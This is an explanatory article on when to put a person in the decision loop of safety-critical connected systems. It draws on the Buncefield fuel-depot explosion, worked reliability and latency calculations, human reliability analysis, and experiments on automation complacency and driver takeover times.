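# Human-in-the-Loop versus Fully Automated Decisions in Safety-Critical Connected Systems

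## How a connected safety system decides, and where a person can enter

A connected safety-critical system is a network of sensors, software and actuators or alerts in which a wrong or late action can injure people. Examples include an insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor, a driverless train, a phone that calls for help after a car crash, and the equipment that keeps a petrol tank from overflowing. Each infers danger from measurements and then either acts or warns someone.

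Designers of connected safety systems have to choose whether to involve a person in the decision step. A person may know that a sensor is broken or that today's alarm is only a test, but people also take time, make mistakes and are sometimes away from the desk. Adding a person can therefore make the system safer or more dangerous, and it is hard to tell which from the usual label, "human in the loop".

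### The loop at a storage tank

When a pipeline fills a tank with petrol, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading over the site's network to a controller, a small industrial computer. If the level is above a limit set by engineers, the controller signals the inlet valve to close, which stops the flow. This is a loop because the controller's action affects the level that the sensor measures next. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists the same parts: sensors, a controller, actuators such as valves and switches, and the communication of variables among them. If the controller triggers a siren or a phone message instead of a valve, somebody must act on the alert to complete the loop.

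Tanks often have two such loops, one automatic and one that relies on a person. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes both. In the automatic loop, a high-level sensor independent of the tank's other instruments feeds a logic solver, which applies the decision rule and closes the valve "without any human action". In the alarm loop, the sensor triggers an annunciator (a horn, a lamp or a message on a screen), and an operator has to decide what to do and act.

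The guidance divides the operator's part into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. Observing is quick if someone is present and other alarms do not obscure the relevant one. Diagnosing and planning are harder, and a good safety record can make them harder still because the operator may never have met the situation before. Acting can mean closing a valve from the control room, or radioing a colleague to go to the right part of the plant and operate a valve by hand.

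Both loops failed at Tank 912 of the Buncefield depot, north of London, on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, reports that the tank's gauge stuck at 03:05. The control-room screen then showed a steady level while petrol kept pouring in. Three alarms depended on the same gauge, and none sounded. The independent switch that should have closed the valves also failed, because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The vapour exploded just after 06:00 and injured more than 40 people.

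### Where the phrase comes from

People often trace the phrase "human in the loop" to Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied remotely supervised machines. In *Humanwashing*, an essay against loose use of the phrase, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest that a drawing by Sheridan's group may be one of the earliest to show such a loop. In the drawing, a sensor and an actuator form a circuit that works without a human, and a longer circuit includes a person at a distance.

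The phrase "man in the loop" dates back to at least 1967, when Smith used it as the title of a volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, written for NASA. *The Man-Machine System Concept* (McRuer and Krendel, 1962) had already described a closed-loop control system made up of a machine and "an actively participating human operator".

These engineers treated the person as a component and wrote equations for it. Smith's equation for a pilot has a gain, a reaction delay normally between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, a lag for nerves and muscles, and terms that the pilot adjusts without conscious effort until the aircraft is steady. This adjustment can take 15 to 30 seconds, which Smith warned could be catastrophic in an emergency. By then autopilots were already taking over the steadying, and the pilot was becoming what Smith called a "systems manager".

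Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) deals with underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. Under supervisory control, such a machine can use its own sensors, actuators and computer to run itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors it and occasionally steers or reprograms it.

One experimental system at MIT could take a nut off a bolt this way. The arm gave the nut half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the nut held, the arm turned it again. The operator had taught it the steps beforehand and could take control at any time by pulling a control stick or pressing a stop button. Because the fast feedback was handled at the arm, a slow link to the operator did much less harm than it would have if the operator had been steering the arm directly.

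### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military systems turned the phrase "in the loop" into a scale of human control. The US Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of in it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three kinds: those that fire only on a human command, those that fire on their own but that an operator can override, and those that need no human involvement.

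Safety systems for a tank or a train can be placed on the same scale, according to a person's role in the decision. A human-in-the-loop system acts only after a person supplies an input or approves the action. A human-on-the-loop system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A fully automated, or human-out-of-the-loop, system goes from sensor reading to action or alert without a person taking part.

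These terms are used inconsistently, so a system's label is worth checking. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons with a human supervisor, which Human Rights Watch classifies as "on the loop." In everyday speech, as Wilson and colleagues observe, someone whom others "keep in the loop" receives information and normally need not act on it. A control loop exists to change something, so an operator who sees on a screen that the valve has closed, but can do nothing more, is in the loop only in the everyday sense.

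Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, match the arrangements to the time available. Waiting for approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits cases where human decisions may be too slow and not every action needs consent. Leaving the person out may suit a machine that cannot communicate regularly with an operator. Matching by time is sensible, but the choice also depends on what the person is there to contribute.

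### Informant, approver, supervisor

An informant gives the system a fact that its instruments do not record. Suppose a technician takes the tank's level sensor away for repair, and the control-room operator reports this to the system. Without the report, the controller might keep using the last value it received and let the tank overflow, or it might treat the missing signal as a fault and shut the valve on a half-empty tank. With the report, it can block deliveries to that tank or switch to another sensor. The operator only has to report what they know, and does not have to judge whether an overflow is coming.

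Staff at Buncefield knew plenty of such facts, but nothing connected them to the decision to fill the tank. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors logged the fault only sometimes, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Staff had also known in April 2004 that an earlier high-level switch on the same tank was not working, yet the tank stayed in use for about three months before a new switch arrived.

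Informants have no fixed place on the in-on-out scale. They are in the loop if the controller waits for their answer. But if they reported hours earlier that the sensor was missing, the shut-off is still fully automated and simply uses better information.

An approver gives permission. Here, when the reading passes the limit, the screen prompts the operator to confirm the shut-off, and the valve stays open until the operator does. If the operator is on the phone, petrol keeps flowing. The approver also has a harder task than the informant, because the approver must judge whether the danger is real, often with only the machine's own reading to go on. The Health and Safety Executive guidance describes a similar case, in which one worker checks another's work. According to the guidance, a checker who relies on the same faulty information will probably repeat the error, and then "the check has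 no benefit". The same applies to a person who checks a machine by looking at its display.

A supervisor watches the system and can intervene to stop it. The valve starts to close by itself, and the operator can cancel. If nobody responds, the shut-off now goes ahead. A supervisor might stop either the delivery or the shut-off, and the two differ greatly in risk. The guidance calls for a manual way to stop the delivery. It advises against overriding the shut-off while a tank is filling, and rules out any override on the output side, where the command goes to the valve.

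A person's power to add a stop depends as much on their attention as on a working control. The screens at Buncefield displayed a red emergency button that was meant to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that. Smith noted in 1967 that a pilot who may have to take over a control loop must already be actively monitoring it, which is difficult for someone who has nothing else to do with the loop for hours.

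### Being wrong and being late

A system of this kind can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an action taken when there is no danger, such as shutting the valve on a tank with room to spare. A miss is a failure to act when there is danger. Misses at a petrol tank are worse, but false alarms also carry a risk, because an abrupt closure can send a pressure surge through the pipework and the flexible hoses that connect a ship to the shore.

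How often an alarm is true depends on the base rate, meaning how often the danger is present among the cases the system judges. If one delivery in a thousand would overflow the tank, and the system catches it but also trips on one in a hundred of the harmless ones, it produces about ten false alarms for every true one, although it is wrong only one percent of the time. Hobbs and Li report that frequent false or nuisance alarms can lead operators to switch a system off, and that one pilot in a study of automatic ground-collision avoidance thought a single mistake would probably be enough. An approver who can filter out false alarms is therefore useful, as long as they don't also reject the true ones.

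Latency is the time from the event in the world to the system's action. At the tank, it includes the sensor, network and controller delays and the time the valve takes to close. If an operator must approve the action, it also includes all four steps of the operator's response. The time budget runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the last moment when action can prevent harm. The Health and Safety Executive guidance applies the same idea to alarms, measuring from when the alarm sounds until the process goes "beyond the point of no return". A protection works only if its latency fits within the time budget.

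A great deal also turns on whether there is a safe state, a condition the system can fall back to without harm. The tank has one, since a closed inlet valve cannot overfill it. Some valves close by themselves when they lose power, so that even a dead controller leaves the tank safe. A train usually has one too. If the signalling system loses track of what lies ahead, it can brake first and let somebody find out why afterwards. The person's slowness then costs minutes of delay and, in most places, no injuries. (A stopped train in a burning tunnel is a different matter.)

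An aircraft in flight has nothing comparable, because there is "no off switch in mid air", as the trade publication Airforce Technology put it. An aircraft that slows down too much falls. Smith describes a pilot who notices that airspeed is below the critical value, then adds power and dives, even at low altitude, because the pilot can't correct anything else without speed. While an aircraft's system waits for a person's answer, the aircraft keeps moving towards whatever is in front of it, so waiting is sometimes the wrong choice.

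### Three questions for the evidence

An operator may know something that the sensors do not measure, such as that the level sensor is in the workshop. An operator looking at a stuck gauge has no such knowledge. Whether a person knows more than the system can also change with the equipment. Later versions of the gauging system at Buncefield could raise an alarm when the level reading disagreed with the filling data, according to the COMAH Competent Authority, and that might have exposed the stuck gauge without relying on anyone's memory.

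There is time to ask a person if the whole loop, including that person's response, fits within the time budget. The estimate should not assume the quickest person on the staff. Under Health and Safety Executive guidance, analysts should consider newcomers and experienced operators who have never seen this particular alarm. Where a safe state exists, the system can enter it before asking. At Buncefield, about two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the overflow, so a shortage of time was not the problem.

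The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), writes that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on its design and on how an organisation carries it out. Working hours and screen layout can both affect how reliable a person's answer is, as the control room at Buncefield shows. Supervisors there worked twelve-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, and with overtime they sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. They had one screen for the gauging system and could fully view only one tank at a time. On the night of the explosion, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

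## What calculation shows about reliability and delay

An operator can cut a system's missed dangers to a tenth when able to act on dangers the system misses, but can multiply them by eleven when the system needs the operator's approval to act, even with the same accuracy in both roles. The calculation is short, but it requires measurements of how often people err and whether they err on the same occasions as the machine.

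### A million cases

Suppose a system classifies a million cases, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its sensor detects 99% of the dangerous cases and gives a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. Without human review, the system catches 990 dangerous cases, misses 10, and acts unnecessarily on 9,990 safe ones.

Suppose every action must now wait for an approver, who correctly judges 90% of true alarms and 90% of false ones, and whose mistakes are independent of the sensor's. The approver rejects 8,991 of the false alarms, leaving 999 false actions. But the approver also rejects 99 of the 990 true alarms, so misses rise from 10 to 109.

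Human approval avoids about 91 false actions for each extra miss it causes (8,991 divided by 99), so it is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 91 false actions. Approval is a poor choice at a petrol tank, where a false action usually means a delayed delivery and a miss can mean an explosion. It might be a good choice where false actions are themselves dangerous, as with emergency braking on a busy motorway.

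The figure of 91 is the product of two ratios. There are about ten false alarms for every true one, and the approver is nine times as likely to reject a false alarm as a true one. The first ratio depends on the base rate, and a more accurate approver raises the second. If 10,000 of the million cases were dangerous, true and false alarms would be equally common, and approval would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than nine times as bad as a false action. With 100,000 dangerous cases, a miss would have to be less bad than a single false action. Approval therefore makes most sense where danger is rare, although the approver also gets the least practice with real danger there.

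If the person instead watches all the cases, and either the sensor or the person can trigger the action, a danger gets through only when both miss it, so misses fall to 1. But the person, still wrong 10% of the time, also reacts to a tenth of the safe cases in which the sensor did not trigger the action. False actions rise to 108,891, an increase of about 11,000 for each additional danger caught.

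This calculation understates the value of the arrangement because it assumes that the person presses the emergency button in one safe case out of ten, which nobody would keep doing. Someone who presses it in one safe case per thousand, and who notices only half the dangers that the sensor misses, would cut misses from 10 to 5 and add about 990 false actions, or about 200 per danger caught. A rarely used button is therefore a far better safeguard than the 90% figure suggests, provided the person still presses it when there is danger.

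Suppose an operator acts as an informant, logging each equipment test beforehand so that the system ignores alarms during the test. If tests take up 1% of the cases but produce half the false alarms, this removes 4,995 false actions. The system also ignores the ten or so dangers that occur during tests, so misses rise to about 20. That is roughly 500 false actions avoided per extra miss, much better than the approver's 91, and the operator doesn't have to judge any alarms. Forgetting to close a log entry would spoil this result, because the system would keep ignoring alarms after the test ended.

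| Arrangement | Dangers missed | False actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor alone | 10 | 9,990 |
| Person must approve each alarm | 109 | 999 |
| Sensor or person can trigger action | 1 | 108,891 |
| Sensor alone, with tests logged beforehand | about 20 | 4,995 |

The calculation gives the same figures for a supervisor who can cancel an action as for the approver, provided the supervisor always answers in time. The two roles differ only when the answer comes late or not at all.

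### How likely an alarm is to be real

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real by combining the sensor's accuracy with the base rate:

P(danger | alarm) = P(alarm | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(alarm)

In this example, one case in a thousand is dangerous, the sensor gives an alarm in 99% of dangerous cases, and 10,980 cases in a million set off an alarm. The probability that an alarm reaching the approver signals real danger is therefore 0.99 × 0.001 ÷ 0.01098, or about 9%, which means about ten false alarms for each real one.

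The approver confirms 891 true alarms and 999 false ones, so an approved alarm has about a 47% chance of being real. That is five times the chance before approval, but the resulting action is still slightly more likely to be needless than necessary. A second, independent approver of equal accuracy would raise the chance to 89%, but the system would then miss 198 dangers, a fifth of the total.

Of the 9,090 alarms that the approver rejected, 99 were real. That is about 1.1%, or eleven times the average rate of real danger across all cases. A designer who treats a rejected alarm as an all-clear therefore discards useful information. Where the time budget allows, a recheck a few minutes later may take little effort.

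All of these calculations assume that the approver stays 90% accurate even when most alarms are false. A person who has learned that ten in eleven alarms are false may start rejecting them out of habit, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Backups and the faults they share

Engineers estimate the combined effect of several safeguards with layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. Each safeguard gets a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when something goes wrong. Suppose an automatic shut-off, called a trip, fails 1 time in 100, and an operator who can close the valve by other means fails 1 time in 10. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 1,000.

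These figures match those in the million cases, where 1 danger in 1,000 got past both sensor and person, and the approver arrangement missed 109 in 1,000. If the trip needs the operator's approval, the tank can overflow when either one fails, so the protection fails about 11% of the time. With the same trip and operator, protection fails about a hundred times as often when the operator must approve the trip as when the operator backs it up.

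When every part of a chain must work, each added part makes the chain less reliable, whether that part is a person or a device. Chambers and Pearson (2011), of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory and Health and Safety Executive, give the example of an automatic level control in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*. They add dangerous failure rates of 3.5 per million hours for the sensor, 1.5 for the logic solver and 5 for the valve. The total is 10 dangerous failures per million hours, or about one in eleven years of continuous use.

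A backup is less useful when it can fail from the same cause as the system it backs up. Suppose the trip fails 10 times in 1,000 demands, and one of those failures comes from a sensor the operator also relies on. In that case, the operator sees the same wrong reading and does nothing. The operator rescues nine-tenths of the other nine failures, leaving 0.9. The total is 1.9 failures per 1,000 demands, nearly double the 1 per 1,000 expected if the trip and the operator failed independently.

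This is a common-cause failure, and better staff can't remove it. Even with an operator who never made mistakes, the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000. Giving the ordinary operator a separate sensor would achieve the same rate. According to Health and Safety Executive guidance, sensors and final elements such as valves typically contribute most to the failure rate of an ordinary control system, so the shared part is often the one most likely to break.

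A full LOPA starts with how often things go wrong in the first place. For each possible cause, the analyst multiplies:

frequency of the cause × probability of the conditions it needs × failure probability of each safeguard × probability that harm follows

The analyst then adds up the results for all the causes and compares the total with a target. In the guidance's example, someone performs a task once a week and makes a particular error 1 time in 100, which gives 0.52 errors a year. Such an error would cause an overflow about once in 1,900 years with the trip and the independent operator above, or about once in 1,000 years with the shared sensor.

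Under the simplest rule in the guidance, an operator who caused the problem gets no credit for responding correctly to the alarm that follows. The once-in-1,900-years figure therefore applies only if one person makes the weekly mistake and another responds to the alarm.

The calculation also counts equipment failures and human errors differently. A gauge can fail at any hour, but if staff reliably check it before each delivery, only failures during filling count. In that case, a gauge that fails once in ten years, on a tank that is filling for a tenth of the year, contributes 0.01 failures a year. An operator can make an error in controlling a delivery only during a delivery, so the analyst counts every such error. As a result, a person who is right 99% of the time can contribute fifty times as many initial failures as a mediocre gauge.

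Multiplying the error rates of two checks can easily overstate their combined reliability. After Buncefield, British fuel sites sent their LOPA studies to the regulator, and Chambers and Pearson describe one in which an operator read a tank gauge and a second operator confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The analysts assigned each operator an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get a joint rate of one in a million. But people at the same site share habits and information, and the second operator may trust the first. If the second operator repeats the first one's error half the time, the joint error rate is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the rate in the study.

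A good test for such claims, from Health and Safety Executive guidance, is what would alert the checker to an error that the person who made it did not notice. If someone forgets to open a valve, and the procedure calls for a check only after the valve has been opened, nobody will check. If someone opens the wrong valve and tells the checker which valve to look at, the checker will confirm that it is open. The person who acts first may also take less care because a check will follow.

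Other studies in the same batch counted low staffing twice, first to argue that few people would be near an explosion and again to argue that few of those people would die. HSL (2016), the laboratory where Chambers worked, still described operators' independence as "problematic" to implement and demonstrate, because the same person often both runs the process and guards against its failure.

### Whether there is time to ask

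However reliable a safeguard is, it also has to fit within the time budget, and AIChE (2023), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, applies this to engineered devices and human procedures alike. For a system with a person in it, the test is a sum:

sensing + transmission + noticing + diagnosis + action ≤ time budget

This example compares a tank that will overflow in 15 minutes with a process that will cause harm in 30 seconds. The times below are illustrative and fair to the operator.

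| Step | Tank | Fast process |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 25 s | 1 s |
| Transmission | 5 s | 1 s |
| Noticing | 1 min | 5 s |
| Diagnosis | 3 min | 10 s |
| Action | 2 min 30 s | 5 s |
| Total | 7 min | 22 s |
| Time budget | 15 min | 30 s |

Without the person, the slower process would take 3 minutes in total and the faster one 7 seconds. Both appear to have time for a person to respond, though the faster one has only 8 seconds to spare.

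The time available to respond at a tank depends partly on its design. The Health and Safety Executive guidance gives the example of a 20-metre tank that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises by up to 4 centimetres a minute. The guidance allows two minutes for the automatic trip and five for the response to the alarm, so it places the trip 8 centimetres below the overfill level and the alarm 20 centimetres below the trip. An alarm 60 centimetres below the overfill level would give the operator the full 15 minutes but would give up 3% of the tank's capacity. A car has no such spare capacity, so it can gain time only by detecting danger from further away or driving more slowly.

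Operators' response times vary, but the calculation so far has treated them as fixed. Suppose that noticing and diagnosis together take a median of 15 seconds in the fast process, and that response times follow a lognormal distribution, with about two-thirds falling between half and twice the median and a long tail of slow ones. The average is then 19 seconds. Sensing, transmission and action use 7 of the 30 seconds, so the average response fits within the 23 seconds left for the operator. But about 27% of responses take longer than 23 seconds, and every one of those is a failure.

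The tank operator has 12 minutes to respond. With a median response time of four minutes and the same relative spread, the operator is late about 6% of the time, which is much better but still too often to ignore in a safeguard. If operators are away for five minutes in every hour, one alarm in twelve sounds while they are absent. The tank operator usually returns in time to respond to these alarms, but in the fast process nearly all of them are answered too late.

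The approver and the supervisor differ in what happens when the person answers late. This calculation applies the 27% rate of late answers to the million cases and assumes that lateness is unrelated to error. If the system does nothing without a timely answer, the approver's 109 misses rise to about 350, with about 730 false actions. If it acts anyway, as it does under a supervisor, there are only about 82 misses but about 3,400 false actions. Acting by default therefore causes about ten more false actions for each extra danger it averts. A designer who thinks a miss is worse than ten false actions should have the system act by default, even after deciding that a person ought to look at every alarm.

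Delay and error are probably related, though. The Health and Safety Executive guidance lists shortage of time among the key influences on whether an operator's response fails, and someone who hurries to meet a deadline may respond in time but wrongly. Analysts also cannot safely apply a response-time curve from one setting to another. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024), which discusses experiments by Japanese reactor operators and manufacturers, cautions that error estimates based on response time depend on the accident scenario and the type of crew.

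### When many machines ask at once

A connected system may send requests to a remote centre, where one group of people serves many machines. Suppose the centre has ten helpers who can each clear two requests a minute, or 20 in total. If 12 requests arrive a minute, the helpers are busy 60% of the time and cope easily. If a surge brings 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 requests a minute for as long as the surge lasts.

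After ten minutes of this surge, 400 requests are waiting, and the last in line will wait 20 minutes for an answer. When arrivals drop back to 12 a minute, the helpers can shorten the queue by only 8 requests a minute, so they need another 50 minutes to clear it, and the delays last an hour in total.

Delays start before demand reaches capacity because requests bunch together by chance. Under standard assumptions (random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times), about 10% of requests have to wait when 12 arrive per minute, and those wait 7.5 seconds on average. At 19 per minute, still within capacity, more than 80% have to wait, and those wait a minute on average. That is too long for a machine with a 30-second time budget, even though the centre's helpers clear every request they receive.

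Real requests are often less random than this. A storm, a power cut or a bad software update can make a whole fleet ask for help within the same few minutes, so a centre staffed for the average day is likely to have too few operators when people most need help. Waiting in a queue is only an inconvenience for systems that can wait in a safe state, but other systems should not depend on the centre for urgent decisions.

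### Where human error rates come from

The approver in the million cases and the operator who backs up the trip both err 1 time in 10. This rate is convenient, and it is the lowest failure rate that the Health and Safety Executive guidance allows for an ordinary alarm with its operator. Human reliability analysis is used to find the right rate for a particular task. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, trace the field to 1950s studies of human error in aircraft weapons systems. They divide the analysis into identifying possible errors, fitting them into a model of the whole system's risk, and estimating their probabilities.

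One of the main methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* set out in the early 1980s. The analyst breaks a job into small steps, looks up an error probability for each in tables, and adjusts it for the circumstances. The tables list quite specific errors, such as selecting the wrong control from a panel. THERP also models dependence, where one person's error makes another's more likely.

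HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, uses broader task categories. According to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill starts with a failure probability of 0.16. The analyst raises this for conditions that make errors more likely. Time pressure alone can multiply it by up to 11, which gives 1.76. Since no probability can exceed 1, the analyst treats failure as certain. By this method, an operator who has little time to diagnose a difficult fault may be no safeguard.

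Chambers and Pearson found fuel-site studies that took the starting probability from HEART but did not adjust it for any of the method's error-producing conditions, which made the operators look more reliable than they were. One engineer used the company's usual error rates without knowing where they came from. None of the studies listed a human factors specialist among its participants. Even a sound estimate is an average, and Chambers and Pearson point out that fatigue, illness, stress and the time of day can change an operator's reliability from hour to hour.

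Researchers have tested these methods against real crews in nuclear power plant simulators, with fourteen crews in an international study and four in an American one. Before seeing the results, teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports that, even without the highest and lowest estimates, predictions for the same task in the international study differed by a factor of about 10 in one group of scenarios and of 30 to 100 in another. In the American study, the factor was mostly between 10 and 30, but it was about 1,000 for the easiest task, mainly because two teams disagreed strongly with the rest.

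The analysts did better at ranking tasks by difficulty, but they tended to underestimate the hardest ones. One of these involved stuck level indicators, similar to the stuck gauge at Buncefield. The crew had lost the normal supply of cooling water, and the procedure told them to switch to an emergency method once the level in two of three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the three indicators had stuck above 12% while the real level fell to zero, so the readings would never have met the condition for switching. Nearly all the analysts estimated a more than 10% chance that the crew would fail to switch before the generators ran dry, but many of their estimates were still below the range that the crews' performance supported.

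The crews that missed the first deadline generally started the emergency cooling soon afterwards. Many analysts had assumed that a crew that failed once would be more likely to fail again, and none had allowed for a first failure making later success more likely. Ignoring dependence between errors usually makes a safety calculation too optimistic, but here the standard way of accounting for it was too pessimistic.

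The choice of method explains only part of the disagreement. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), nine teams applied four methods, with at least two teams using each. Teams using the same method reached different answers, partly because they estimated the required time differently or disagreed about whether a crew would recover from an early mistake. Some teams agreed on the total error probability but attributed it to different causes, one to diagnosis and another to carrying out the response. A designer trying to reduce the error would get different advice from each. Overall, the predictions were closer together than in the international study, perhaps because the analysts had visited the plant and talked to its trainers.

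A tenfold uncertainty in the error rate can reverse a design decision. If the approver in the million cases is right 99% of the time instead of 90%, approval is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 1,000 times as bad as a false action. If the approver is right only half the time, the limit is 10 times. Analysts who disagree as much as those in the simulator studies could therefore recommend opposite designs for the same system in good faith.

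A handful of simulator runs also cannot establish how reliably people perform a task. If crews fail 1 time in 10, ten crews in a row will still succeed about 35% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that people fail less than 1 time in 1,000, as some of the fuel-site studies assumed, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

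## Experiments on people who check machines

The calculations so far gave the operator a fixed error rate. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the rate depends heavily on how much of the work a machine has taken over. Writing mainly about process plants, she observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the rare and difficult cases, and the operator no longer does the everyday work that used to provide practice for them.

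### The jobs left over

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring an automatic controller may be a novice again. This loss of skill matters most when the operator has to take over, because by then something has usually gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions.

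Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine can't prepare this way and acts on very little information.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention. This is a weak remedy because, as Bainbridge put it, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

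A deeper difficulty arises when the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator can't check such decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is odd to use that same judgement to check the computer.

### Watching for a failure

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice a machine's failures. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a PC flight simulation. They steered by hand, managed the fuel and monitored an automatic routine meant to detect system malfunctions. When the routine missed one, the person had to catch it. For some people, the routine's reliability stayed at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low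 and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught about 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with about 82% for people whose routine kept changing. In the petrol tank calculation, an operator who caught only a third of the trip's failures would leave nearly 7 overflows per 1,000 demands instead of 1.

When monitoring was the only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied, so they were able to see the malfunctions. When they had other tasks, as most control-room operators do, they seem to have given their attention to the tasks that plainly needed it, which is sensible as long as the automated routine doesn't miss anything.

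Not every experiment has found such a loss. In a simulated air traffic control task, a computer flagged possible conflicts between aircraft but occasionally failed to flag one. The results did not support the researchers' prediction that people who had the computer's help would be less alert, and miss more of the unflagged conflicts, than people who worked without it.

Psychologists call it complacency when people check a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. It can lead to an error of omission, where the person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, or an error of commission, where the person follows wrong advice. A supervisor who relies on the machine's alarms risks errors of omission, and an approver who confirms a false alarm makes an error of commission.

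In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, so adding a second person may not prevent it.

### More automation, harder failures

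Eighteen experiments have compared different degrees of automation on the same task. The steps of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A higher degree of automation means the machine does more of one step or takes over a later one.

More automation generally went with better performance while the machine worked, and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation between automation and performance was 0.51 in normal running (16 experiments) and −0.34 after a breakdown (9 experiments). Both correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also selected or carried out the action.

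A likely reason is that people who choose the action themselves keep track of the situation and can carry on when the machine stops. At the tank, one screen might show the level, the filling rate and the minutes left before an overflow, and leave the decision to the operator. Another might prompt the operator to confirm that the valve should close. On this evidence, the second screen would give better results on ordinary days but leave the operator less prepared if it went blank.

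The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and the analysis counted whether each difference was statistically significant but ignored its size. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex plant. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable.

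### Taking back the wheel

The best measurements of how long people need to take back control from an automated system come from driving. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, defines several levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound or a message.

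Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. They measured take-over time from the request to take control, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for the 520 conditions tested ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which doesn't include the variation between individual drivers within each condition.

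Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, such as a collision less than eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The figure of nearly 20 seconds comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The overall average therefore depends partly on how much time experimenters allowed, and designers should not treat it as a fixed human limit.

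Some of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of causes. Zhang and colleagues found these average differences:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
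| Any takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The effect of a second takeover matters for the rest of the data because in 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition. Many of the recorded times therefore come from drivers who had just practised, whereas a driver on a real motorway may be facing the first takeover in months. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted, who would have crashed.

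When drivers must take over from an automated vehicle, the slowest responses matter more to safety than the average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and reports that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment it lists, young drivers in heavy traffic with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. They had seven seconds to respond, a common time budget in this research. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, about one driver in 90 would not have started to steer or brake within that time.

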